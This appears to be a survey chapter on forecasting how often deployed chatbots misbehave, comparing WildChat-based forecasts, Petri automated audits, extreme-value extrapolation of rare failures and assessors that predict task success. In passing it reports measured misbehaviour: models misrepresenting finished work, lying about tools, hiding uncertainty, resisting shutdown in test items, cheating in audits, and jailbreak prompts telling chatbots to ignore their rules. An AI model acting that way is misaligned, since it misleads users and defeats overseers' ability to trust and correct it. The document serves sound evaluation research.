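Unlike a red team's files, WildChat includes conversations whether or not the chatbot failed in them. But its users chose to come, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that many work in IT or followed links on Reddit, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. Two automatic filters together flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic, and most of what one of them flagged was sexual. One jailbreak prompt, a text that tells the chatbot to ignore its rules, occurs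 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that heavy users dominate it compared with a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

A failure rate depends on what people ask as well as on how the AI system answers. Suppose 6% of public conversations ask for erotic fiction and a new version breaks the rules in 1% of those. That is 60 bad replies per 100,000 conversations. If only 2% of private conversations ask for it, the same version produces 20 per 100,000, and the forecast based on public conversations is three times too high. An outsider could correct this by reweighting the topics, but only if the developer published how common each topic is in private conversations.

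### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those they had measured in ChatGPT after each release. The mean factor error was 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. These seem to be geometric means, which a single huge miss affects less than it affects an ordinary mean. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a geometric mean of 1.75 for the private forecasts and an ordinary mean of 2.6. With an error of 2.44, the real rate behind a forecast of 40 failures per 100,000 could be 16 or 98.

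Forecasts from WildChat were probably less accurate than the simplest baseline, which repeats GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. That baseline has a geometric mean error of about 1.8, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. The comparison is rough, because the 2.44 covers three versions and an outsider would have needed OpenAI's private figures to use the baseline. But OpenAI has now published GPT-5.4's rates in all twenty categories, so anyone who forecasts a later version from WildChat should check whether the forecast is more accurate than repeating those rates.

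Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two versions would misbehave less in a given category. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, which is statistically significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.0025), but someone who used them to choose a version would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two of the same researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), report somewhat different numbers. They added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and used a slightly different list of 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Within that range, a forecast of 40 per 100,000 is consistent with a real rate of about 4 to 440 per 100,000.

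The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, but much of that could come from some kinds of failure always being more common than others. Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the five models within each category, which removes this effect, and found a mean rank correlation of 0.57 with the order in real use. This result and the one for calculator hacking (using a search tool to do sums) are better evidence that WildChat prompts reveal differences between models. GPT-5.1 did this on WildChat prompts about as often as it had in ChatGPT, although the prompts were written long before any model used search tools this way.

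None of the hypotheses that OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4 concerned WildChat. Outsiders therefore have no dated record of how the researchers planned this comparison.

### Grading without the reasoning trace

OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's written reasoning, which outsiders generally can't see, so both studies repeated the grading without it. The mean factor error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. Forecasts of disallowed content don't have this problem because their graders don't need the reasoning.

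The difference in the paper was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily miss a real loss. Results also differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In the post, the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact. A grader that sees only a confident wrong answer can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

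For some categories, removing the reasoning changes what the grader measures. Without it, a grader can't tell fabricated facts from honest mistakes, so it can at best count false statements. The rates of fabrication and of false statements might be close for one model version and far apart for the next, and an outsider couldn't tell.

### Categories tied to agentic work

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their categories most relevant to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

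That figure is hard to reconcile with the others. No factor error can be below 1, so if those six of the eight misalignment categories averaged at least 37, all eight would average at least 28, but the post gives 3.6. It may be that 3.6 is a geometric mean and 37 comes from comparing ordinary means, which a few very large misses can dominate. The direction of the difference is safer to rely on, and the binomial log score also supports it.

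The direction is expected given the data. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The people writing them in 2023 were not asking an agent to search twenty websites or repair a code base. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in the coding agent Codex. Nobody has shown that WildChat predicts anything about Codex, and its predictions would probably be less accurate there.

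### Why old conversations still predict

WildChat forecasts needed no conversion because a random sample from WildChat contains requests for recipes and cover letters in roughly their usual proportions, so the failure rates start out on about the right scale. OpenAI had selected its Challenging Prompts for past failures, so it had to fit the failure rates on them to private data before it could use them as forecasts.

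Only the prompts are old, since the new version writes the replies that the grader marks. Its faults can therefore appear if someone in 2023 made the kind of request that triggers them. WildChat can't reveal a fault that appears only when people use a feature that didn't exist at the time.

An outsider can check how much a failure rate depends on the choice of conversations by splitting them into groups and measuring the rate in each. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) splits WildChat prompts by date, user group and region to study how prompts change. If the failure rate in one category were five times higher for early 2024 than for mid-2023, a forecast for 2026 would deserve little trust. Similar rates would be encouraging but would not rule out larger changes since then.

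Newer public data isn't necessarily better. The largest public release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that it includes only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. Such a filter removes many of the conversations in which a chatbot would produce sexual or hateful content, so forecasts for those categories would probably be too low. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the same release and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. An evaluator who sampled the most recent months to get closer to current use could end up with requests sent by software.

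Another collection, *sharetrawl*, held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026. Its maintainers update it weekly and keep toxic output in it. Users chose to share these conversations publicly, and people are probably more likely to share a funny or shocking reply than a dull one. That makes the collection useful for finding new failures but risky for estimating how common they are.

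### What outsiders can conclude

The validation covers OpenAI's reasoning models in consumer ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. For example, a Claude model given a conversation with several turns would have to continue from answers that GPT-3.5 wrote.

Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same safety and sampling software as the real product, but a university group using the public programming interface lacks ChatGPT's instructions and some of its safeguards. Differences of this kind caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's own forecasts, so the factor of 2.44 is probably optimistic for an outsider.

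Another weakness of public test data is that developers can train on it. Zhao and colleagues recommend WildChat for training chatbots and trained one on it as a demonstration. If a developer trained a new version to refuse the harmful requests in WildChat, its failure rate on WildChat could fall much further than its failure rate in real use.

Only someone with the private outcomes can detect any of these problems. OpenAI had the real rates, so it could tell that WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44. An outsider can produce a forecast for another company's chatbot in the same way but has no real rates to compare it with. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the comparison on their own models.

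A stronger arrangement wouldn't require anyone to release private conversations. Before a release, an outside group could register forecasts made from public data, together with the grader's instructions. The developer would then run that grader on a random sample of real conversations and publish the counts. Because the forecasters would have no access to the logs, outsiders wouldn't have to trust the developer to know that the forecasts were outcome-blind. They would still have to trust the published counts, unless an auditor could inspect the sampling.

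### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by giving them 10,000 WildChat prompts and asking GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They had no real rates for the other companies' models, so they compared their ranking with scores from Petri, a tool for automated audits.

In the process described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as a hospital whose managers are hiding something. One language model, the auditor, plays the users and invents the tools, while the model under test responds. Another language model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has since transferred the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). The scores that OpenAI used came from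 a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay in which Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from their release dates.

Eleven models appeared in both sets. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. If there were no ties, one model's rank must have differed by two places between the rankings and two others' by one place.

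Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to the high-stakes situations Petri was built for. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, in which case both tests measure the same everyday quality.

The sample size is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. With 10,000 prompts, a failure must occur in about 1 in 3,300 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so common faults must determine most of the WildChat score. Anthropic describes Petri's "misaligned behavior" score as a deliberate catch-all, which also gives the explanation some support. One could test it directly by ranking the models on a narrow Petri score, such as attempts to undermine oversight, and checking whether the WildChat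 ranking still matches.

Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Leike reports that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all became more aligned during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend on WildChat. A list of the eleven models from oldest to newest might therefore match both rankings fairly well. That list would have been a natural baseline, but the post doesn't include it.

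The choice of judge could also matter. Anthropic found that GPT-5, as a judge, rated several OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did. Sheahan and Carroll raised the same worry about their own judge and repeated the grading with o3, which reversed only 5 of 105 pairs. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out leniency that both judges share.

Even perfect agreement between the two tests would not show that either one predicts deployment. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that Petri's absolute scores depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios, so they can't serve as failure rates. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Petri's transcripts were judged more realistic than transcripts of real use in only 4.6% of comparisons for one kind of audit, and in 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The extra realism did not significantly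 change how often the models cheated. Unrealistic tests therefore aren't always misleading, but only outcomes from real use can show which ones are.

Results from WildChat matched those from Petri far better (0.973) than they matched the order of OpenAI's models in real use (0.57). The second comparison was harder because it ranked five models from one company separately in each category. OpenAI could make a fairer comparison with data it already has, by ranking those five models on their overall failure rate in real use and checking which test comes closer to that order. A random ordering of the five models would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely right.

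## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably be missing from a test of one million, but a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Deployment simulation and public chat logs can't solve this, because both depend on counting failures in the sample. Researchers have instead tried extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small sample, or oversampling risky cases and correcting for it afterwards.

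### Elicitation probabilities

Evaluators usually collect one reply per query and mark it as a failure or not. But replies are partly random, so a language model may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% drew at least one harmful reply.

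Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when users ask each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

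Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one in n queries meets or exceeds. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest value estimates Q(1,000) and the tenth highest estimates Q(100). The developer wants Q(100,000), but the sample is too small to estimate it directly.

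Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distribution, whatever the draws themselves look like. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score and assume that the maximum score follows the Gumbel family:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If μ and β are the location and scale of a Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a score ψ is

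S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

The approximation holds for high scores, because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast Q(n), they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). Under this linear fit, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

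Suppose the ten riskiest of 1,000 queries lie exactly on such a line, from 0.1% for the tenth to 1% for the riskiest. The fit gives a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, and −ln Q(n) shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about one time in eight, although no query in the sample succeeded more than one time in a hundred.

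The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest query in the sample had an elicitation probability of 3% instead of 1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 36%. This could happen by chance, since about one in five samples of 1,000 will contain a query at 3% or above even if the line in the table is exactly right.

The theory also does not guarantee a straight line. If the scores followed a normal distribution, their maximum would still approach the Gumbel family, but the line would bend because a normal tail thins out increasingly fast. A straight line fitted to the ten highest scores would then overestimate the risk, and more so at larger n. Jones and colleagues found errors of this kind when they used their forecasts to choose between two red-teaming models. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and by more when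 they extrapolated further.

### Tests on up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, then divided the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts therefore covered 10 to 900 times as many queries as the evaluation sets.

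Most of the tests measured the probability that a system would write one particular sentence, or a key word in it, rather than how often it gave useful instructions. Calculating this probability takes a single pass through the model. Repeated sampling would have taken far more computation. Asking 1,000 queries 1,000 times each takes a million replies, ten times as many as asking 100,000 queries once.

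The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, not only the highest ten. The table converts the average errors on a logarithmic scale into typical factor errors:

| Quantity | Extrapolation from the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The method beat its baseline on all three, but its average error, a factor of 47, is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000 to produce that average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so many of these misses may have had little practical importance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

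Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate. The typical error in worst-query risk was a factor of about 105 with 100 queries and about 22 with 1,000. For behaviour frequency, the researchers also drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic and averaged the forecasts. This reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to 2.4, which means that much of the error came from chance in which queries were drawn. A developer can't expect to match the averaged forecast, because 1,000 sets of 100 queries require 100,000 draws, as many as the whole collection contains.

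A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in each reply. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for the natural baseline of reusing the highest value in the evaluation set. When the worst query's risk rose from below 50% in the evaluation set to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the method wrongly predicted such a rise, which matters because the method tends to overestimate.

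Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the baseline. When they combined random groups of ten questions into one measure, their method and the baseline did about equally well.

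### Queries from the same source

In these tests, one generator wrote all the queries, and the researchers then split them into evaluation and deployment sets. No query had to appear in both sets, so the deployment set is a fair test of whether the tail continues as the line predicts, though it can't show whether real users write queries like the generator's. Jones and colleagues say that they studied changes only in the number of queries, and that real adversaries may adapt to the system.

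If users adapt, the forecast could be wrong even if the fit is sound. Suppose one real user in 10,000 pastes in a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, and the generator never writes anything like it. A forecast from the generator's queries might give the worst query in 100,000 a 13% chance of causing the failure, but about ten in 100,000 real queries would have a 30% chance. People also copy popular jailbreaks from one another, so these queries are not independent draws.

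Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model answers it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer the original harmfully about once in a million attempts and the worst rewrite 19% of the time.

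Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, directly measured how the source of test prompts affects the measured rate of a behaviour. They used small language models to generate strings of tokens as prompts and estimated how often each tested model's reply ran past 20,000 tokens. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models exceeded that length on 54.5% of the prompts from one source and 0.93% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

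A test of both scale and source would use real conversations from different periods. A developer could fit the line to 10,000 queries from a beta test in May, register the forecast, and compare it with the results from a million queries in June. Jones and colleagues suggest beta tests as a source of evaluation queries, and they expect the method could extend to billions. Their tests extrapolated by a factor of less than 1,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, says extrapolation is inherently difficult to evaluate.

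### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

Better elicitation probabilities would improve the input to the fit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about its own estimator, which it describes as complementary to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The standard tool is importance sampling. The evaluator draws k replies from a proposal, a modified system that fails much more often, and weights each failure to correct for this:

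estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original system writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal does. The expected value of each term is

Σ q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × h(x)

where the sums run over all possible replies. The right-hand side is the true failure probability, so the estimate is unbiased. This works only if the proposal has some chance of producing every failure that the original can produce.

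Suppose a system gives a certain harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal gives it 1 time in 5. Each occurrence of that reply in a sample from the proposal then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the system's true rate. About 95% of ordinary samples of 500 replies would contain no harmful reply.

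The variance becomes very large when the proposal rarely produces a failure that is relatively common in the original. Suppose the system has two harmful replies, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal produces the first 1 time in 5 and the second 1 time in 100,000, so their weights are 0.00025 and 5. In 99.5% of samples of 500, the second reply doesn't appear and the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the rest, it appears once and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The average over many samples is correct, but an evaluator normally has just one. When the second reply doesn't appear, every failure in the sample has the same small weight, so the evaluator can't tell from the sample that anything is missing.

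Angell and colleagues build their proposals by changing the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. To limit the importance weights, they can mix the proposal's probabilities with the original model's at every token. This keeps the weights finite, but with an equal mixture, the weight of a 100-token reply can still reach 2¹⁰⁰. They can also use the proposal to generate only the first few tokens and the original model to finish the reply, so that only those first tokens affect the weight. They search on a tenth of the queries to select the combination that comes closest to the ideal proposal. Building these proposals requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

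A method's settings can matter as much as the method itself. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a related technique that needs a guide to identify which partial replies are heading towards the rare event. One guide gave an estimate of 0.8 in 10,000 with a spread of ±0.1, while another gave 1.3 in 10,000 with a spread of ±3.4.

### Comparing estimates with a known truth

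Researchers can check a rare-event estimate against one very large ordinary sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this for three tiny language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs made a model choose a particular next token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs and used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities.

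They scored the estimates with a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. On the largest of the three models, the two importance-sampling methods had average losses of 1.5 and 1.9, compared with 2.6 for giving every token the same best-fitting estimate. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations averaged 2.2. It has the advantage of working without finding any failing inputs, whereas importance sampling returns zero if it finds none.

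Wu and Hilton finished developing their methods on four types of input before testing them on four others, a precaution that Jones and colleagues don't report. But Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly to remove estimates of zero. Someone who needs a rare-event estimate won't have those true probabilities and would have to use the raw estimates, which would probably do worse.

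Angell and colleagues used full replies from five models, which is more realistic, but they had less reliable reference values to check their estimates against. They compared estimates from 1,000 weighted replies with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two agreed well. However, if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 replies contain no failure 37% of the time, and they left out queries with no observed failures. The check therefore supports the method down to probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 but provides little evidence about much smaller ones. The researchers estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for one of Phi-4's answers. At that rate, one would expect a single failure in about 200 billion ordinary replies.

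They also tested a forecast for unseen queries by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. The forecast was accurate, but each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly all requests must have had rewrites in both sets. Assigning whole requests to one set or the other would have been a better test.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps that are each fairly common. They start with 1,000 prompts, keep the tenth with the longest replies, and generate variations whose replies are at least as long. Then they repeat the process. If 20% of the prompts produce replies of the target length after two such steps, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. The average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling in all four cases they checked. They don't claim that the method is accurate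 for probabilities much smaller than the ones in those cases.

### How large the test set must be

For a failure with probability p per conversation, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Testing a predicted rate of one in ten million takes 30 million conversations. Seeing one failure would show that the failure exists but would give only a very rough estimate of its rate. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 failures, or a billion conversations at the predicted rate.

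An evaluator can use many fewer test queries by specifying the rival prediction first. Suppose a developer forecasts that one query in 50,000 has an elicitation probability above 50%, and the rival forecast is one in 500,000. In a sample of 250,000 queries, the average number of such queries would be five under the developer's forecast and 0.5 under the rival's. If the evaluator rejects the developer's forecast when fewer than two turn up, there is a 4% chance of rejecting it when it is right and a 91% chance of rejecting it when the rival is right.

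The evaluator doesn't have to measure all 250,000 elicitation probabilities precisely. Asking each query five times will produce at least one failure from 97% or more of the queries with elicitation probabilities above 50%. The evaluator can then repeat only the queries that failed at least once, asking each a hundred more times. The first stage takes 1.25 million replies, compared with 25 million for asking every query a hundred times.

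Importance sampling can further reduce the number of answers needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples more heavily from inputs that are likely to cause errors and reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%. At an error rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need 100 million answers for the same precision. But if the developer used importance sampling to make the forecast, the evaluator should test it with a different proposal distribution or an ordinary random sample. Any failure that a shared proposal distribution never produces would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, so their agreement would not show that the forecast was right.

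## Predicting success or failure on single tasks

An AI system's overall failure rate isn't enough to predict whether it will get the next task right. For example, a firm may know that a system answers 75% of its tax questions correctly, but not which questions to give to an accountant instead. An assessor is a predictive model that takes a task as input and estimates, before the system runs, the probability that the system will solve it. The firm can then pass tasks with low estimates to a person or a different system.

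To build an assessor, researchers need a record of which tasks the system solved and which it failed. They turn the text of each task into numbers, often an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings), and train an ordinary classifier to predict success from them. The records usually come from benchmarks, because few other sources have thousands of graded answers from the same system.

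### PredictaBoard and the accuracy-rejection curve

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) is a common test for assessors. It contains the results of 41 language models on each of 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects such as law and engineering. For 38 of the models, it also contains results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It splits MMLU-Pro at random into fixed parts for fitting, selecting and testing assessors, and uses all of BIG-Bench Hard as a second test under distribution shift. An assessor may use the task and the language model's internal activations on reading it, but not the answer.

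A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues score each assessor together with its AI system. They sort the tasks by the assessor's estimate, reject those below some threshold, and calculate the system's accuracy on the rest. The accuracy-rejection curve shows this accuracy for every possible rejection rate. Here is an example with ten tasks:

| Task | Estimated chance of success | Outcome | Tasks rejected | Accuracy on this task and those above |
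|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | solved | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | solved | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | solved | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | failed | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | solved | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 65% | solved | 40% | 83% |
| 7 | 55% | failed | 30% | 71% |
| 8 | 45% | solved | 20% | 75% |
| 9 | 30% | failed | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | failed | 0% | 60% |

The predictably valid region is the largest share of tasks that the assessor can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the region in the example covers six tasks, or 60%, because the system fails on only one of the top six. With a tolerance of 10%, it shrinks to three tasks. If the system had solved task 4, the region at 10% would have doubled to six tasks, so ten tasks are far too few to measure the region. Even with no failures, it takes 59 accepted tasks to show with 95% confidence that the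 error rate is below 5%.

The definition also makes assessors look slightly better than they are. It uses the lowest threshold that keeps errors below the tolerance on the test data, but users have to choose a threshold before they know the outcomes. A fairer test would fix the threshold on the data reserved for selecting assessors, then report the share of test tasks accepted and the error rate among them.

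Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 12 simple assessors on each language model, for a total of 492 pairs. Most did slightly better or worse than guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs had fairly large regions at a tolerance of 20%, but the most accurate language model was already right 75% of the time without rejecting anything. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and almost disappeared below 5%. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, especially for calibration.

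For the best pair at the 20% tolerance, the researchers looked at the assessor's worst mistakes. The questions where it was most confident that the language model would succeed, but the model failed, were short, and many seemed straightforward. The questions where it was least confident, but the model succeeded, were very long. This assessor may have learned little more than that long questions tend to be hard.

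### Describing a new system by 100 reference tasks

Fitting an assessor to one system takes thousands of graded answers from that system, and developers replace their systems often. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this work by using the records of older systems:

1. Take a collection of benchmark tasks that many older systems have attempted, and choose about 100 of them as reference tasks.
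2. Fit a single assessor to all the older systems. Its inputs are the features of a task and the system's results on the 100 reference tasks.
3. Run the new system on the reference tasks only.
4. Give those results to the assessor along with any new task.

If older systems that failed certain reference tasks also tended to fail at long division, the assessor will predict that a new system failing those tasks is unlikely to succeed at long division.

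The researchers tested this on 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets, which they gave to 14 OpenAI models, and on 4,285 questions with published results for 30 models from several companies. They deliberately chose new systems that were unlike the old ones. The new systems were all versions of GPT-4 in the first collection and models from Anthropic and Meta in the second.

When the researchers divided the questions at random, the method did only slightly worse than assessors fitted to the new system's own results. In the larger collection, those assessors needed more than 26,000 graded answers from the new system, compared with 100 for the method. Choosing the reference tasks at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis. However, the researchers chose to use 100 reference tasks because performance on the test set stopped improving at about that number,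 which is a mild form of tuning on the test data.

The method was much less successful when Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo held out whole kinds of question, such as everything on arithmetic or everything on law. AUROC was low on most of these splits, and no method was consistently best. The reference method sometimes did worse than a baseline that did not use the new system's results, or one that did not use the older systems. They suggest that language models may simply be hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks, but that better features than embeddings might help. Later work with different features supports the second explanation.

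### Rating what a task demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues; preprint March 2025, *Nature* April 2026) replaced embeddings with ratings that a person can read. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, and their consensus agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings.

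In the Sally–Anne test, for example, test-takers must predict where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(level − 1) should be able to solve a question, which is one in a thousand at level 4. That can't be right for the Sally–Anne test, which most children pass by the age of five. The researchers say the levels still need proper calibration. A mistake that stretches or compresses a whole scale barely affects their main predictions, which depend only on the order of the levels.

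The same scales measure the AI system's abilities. To estimate its ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the success rate against the demand level, and find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form the system's ability profile. In the preprint's simplified example, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) is predicted to fail a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand exceeds the second ability.

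A small reasoning model made by DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities. It solved 13.3% of the harder half of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. A system with a 60% chance of meeting each of three independent demands will meet all three only 22% of the time, so someone who compared each ability separately with a demand of 4 might have wrongly expected the model to solve more than half of the OlymMATH problems.

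The main accuracy figures don't come from comparing profiles. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict success directly from the 18 ratings and a further rating for how hard the answer is to guess. They tested the forests in three ways:

| Test data | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
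| Tasks absent from the fitting data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Benchmarks absent from the fitting data | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate language models. Small models were harder to predict, so an unweighted average would probably be lower.

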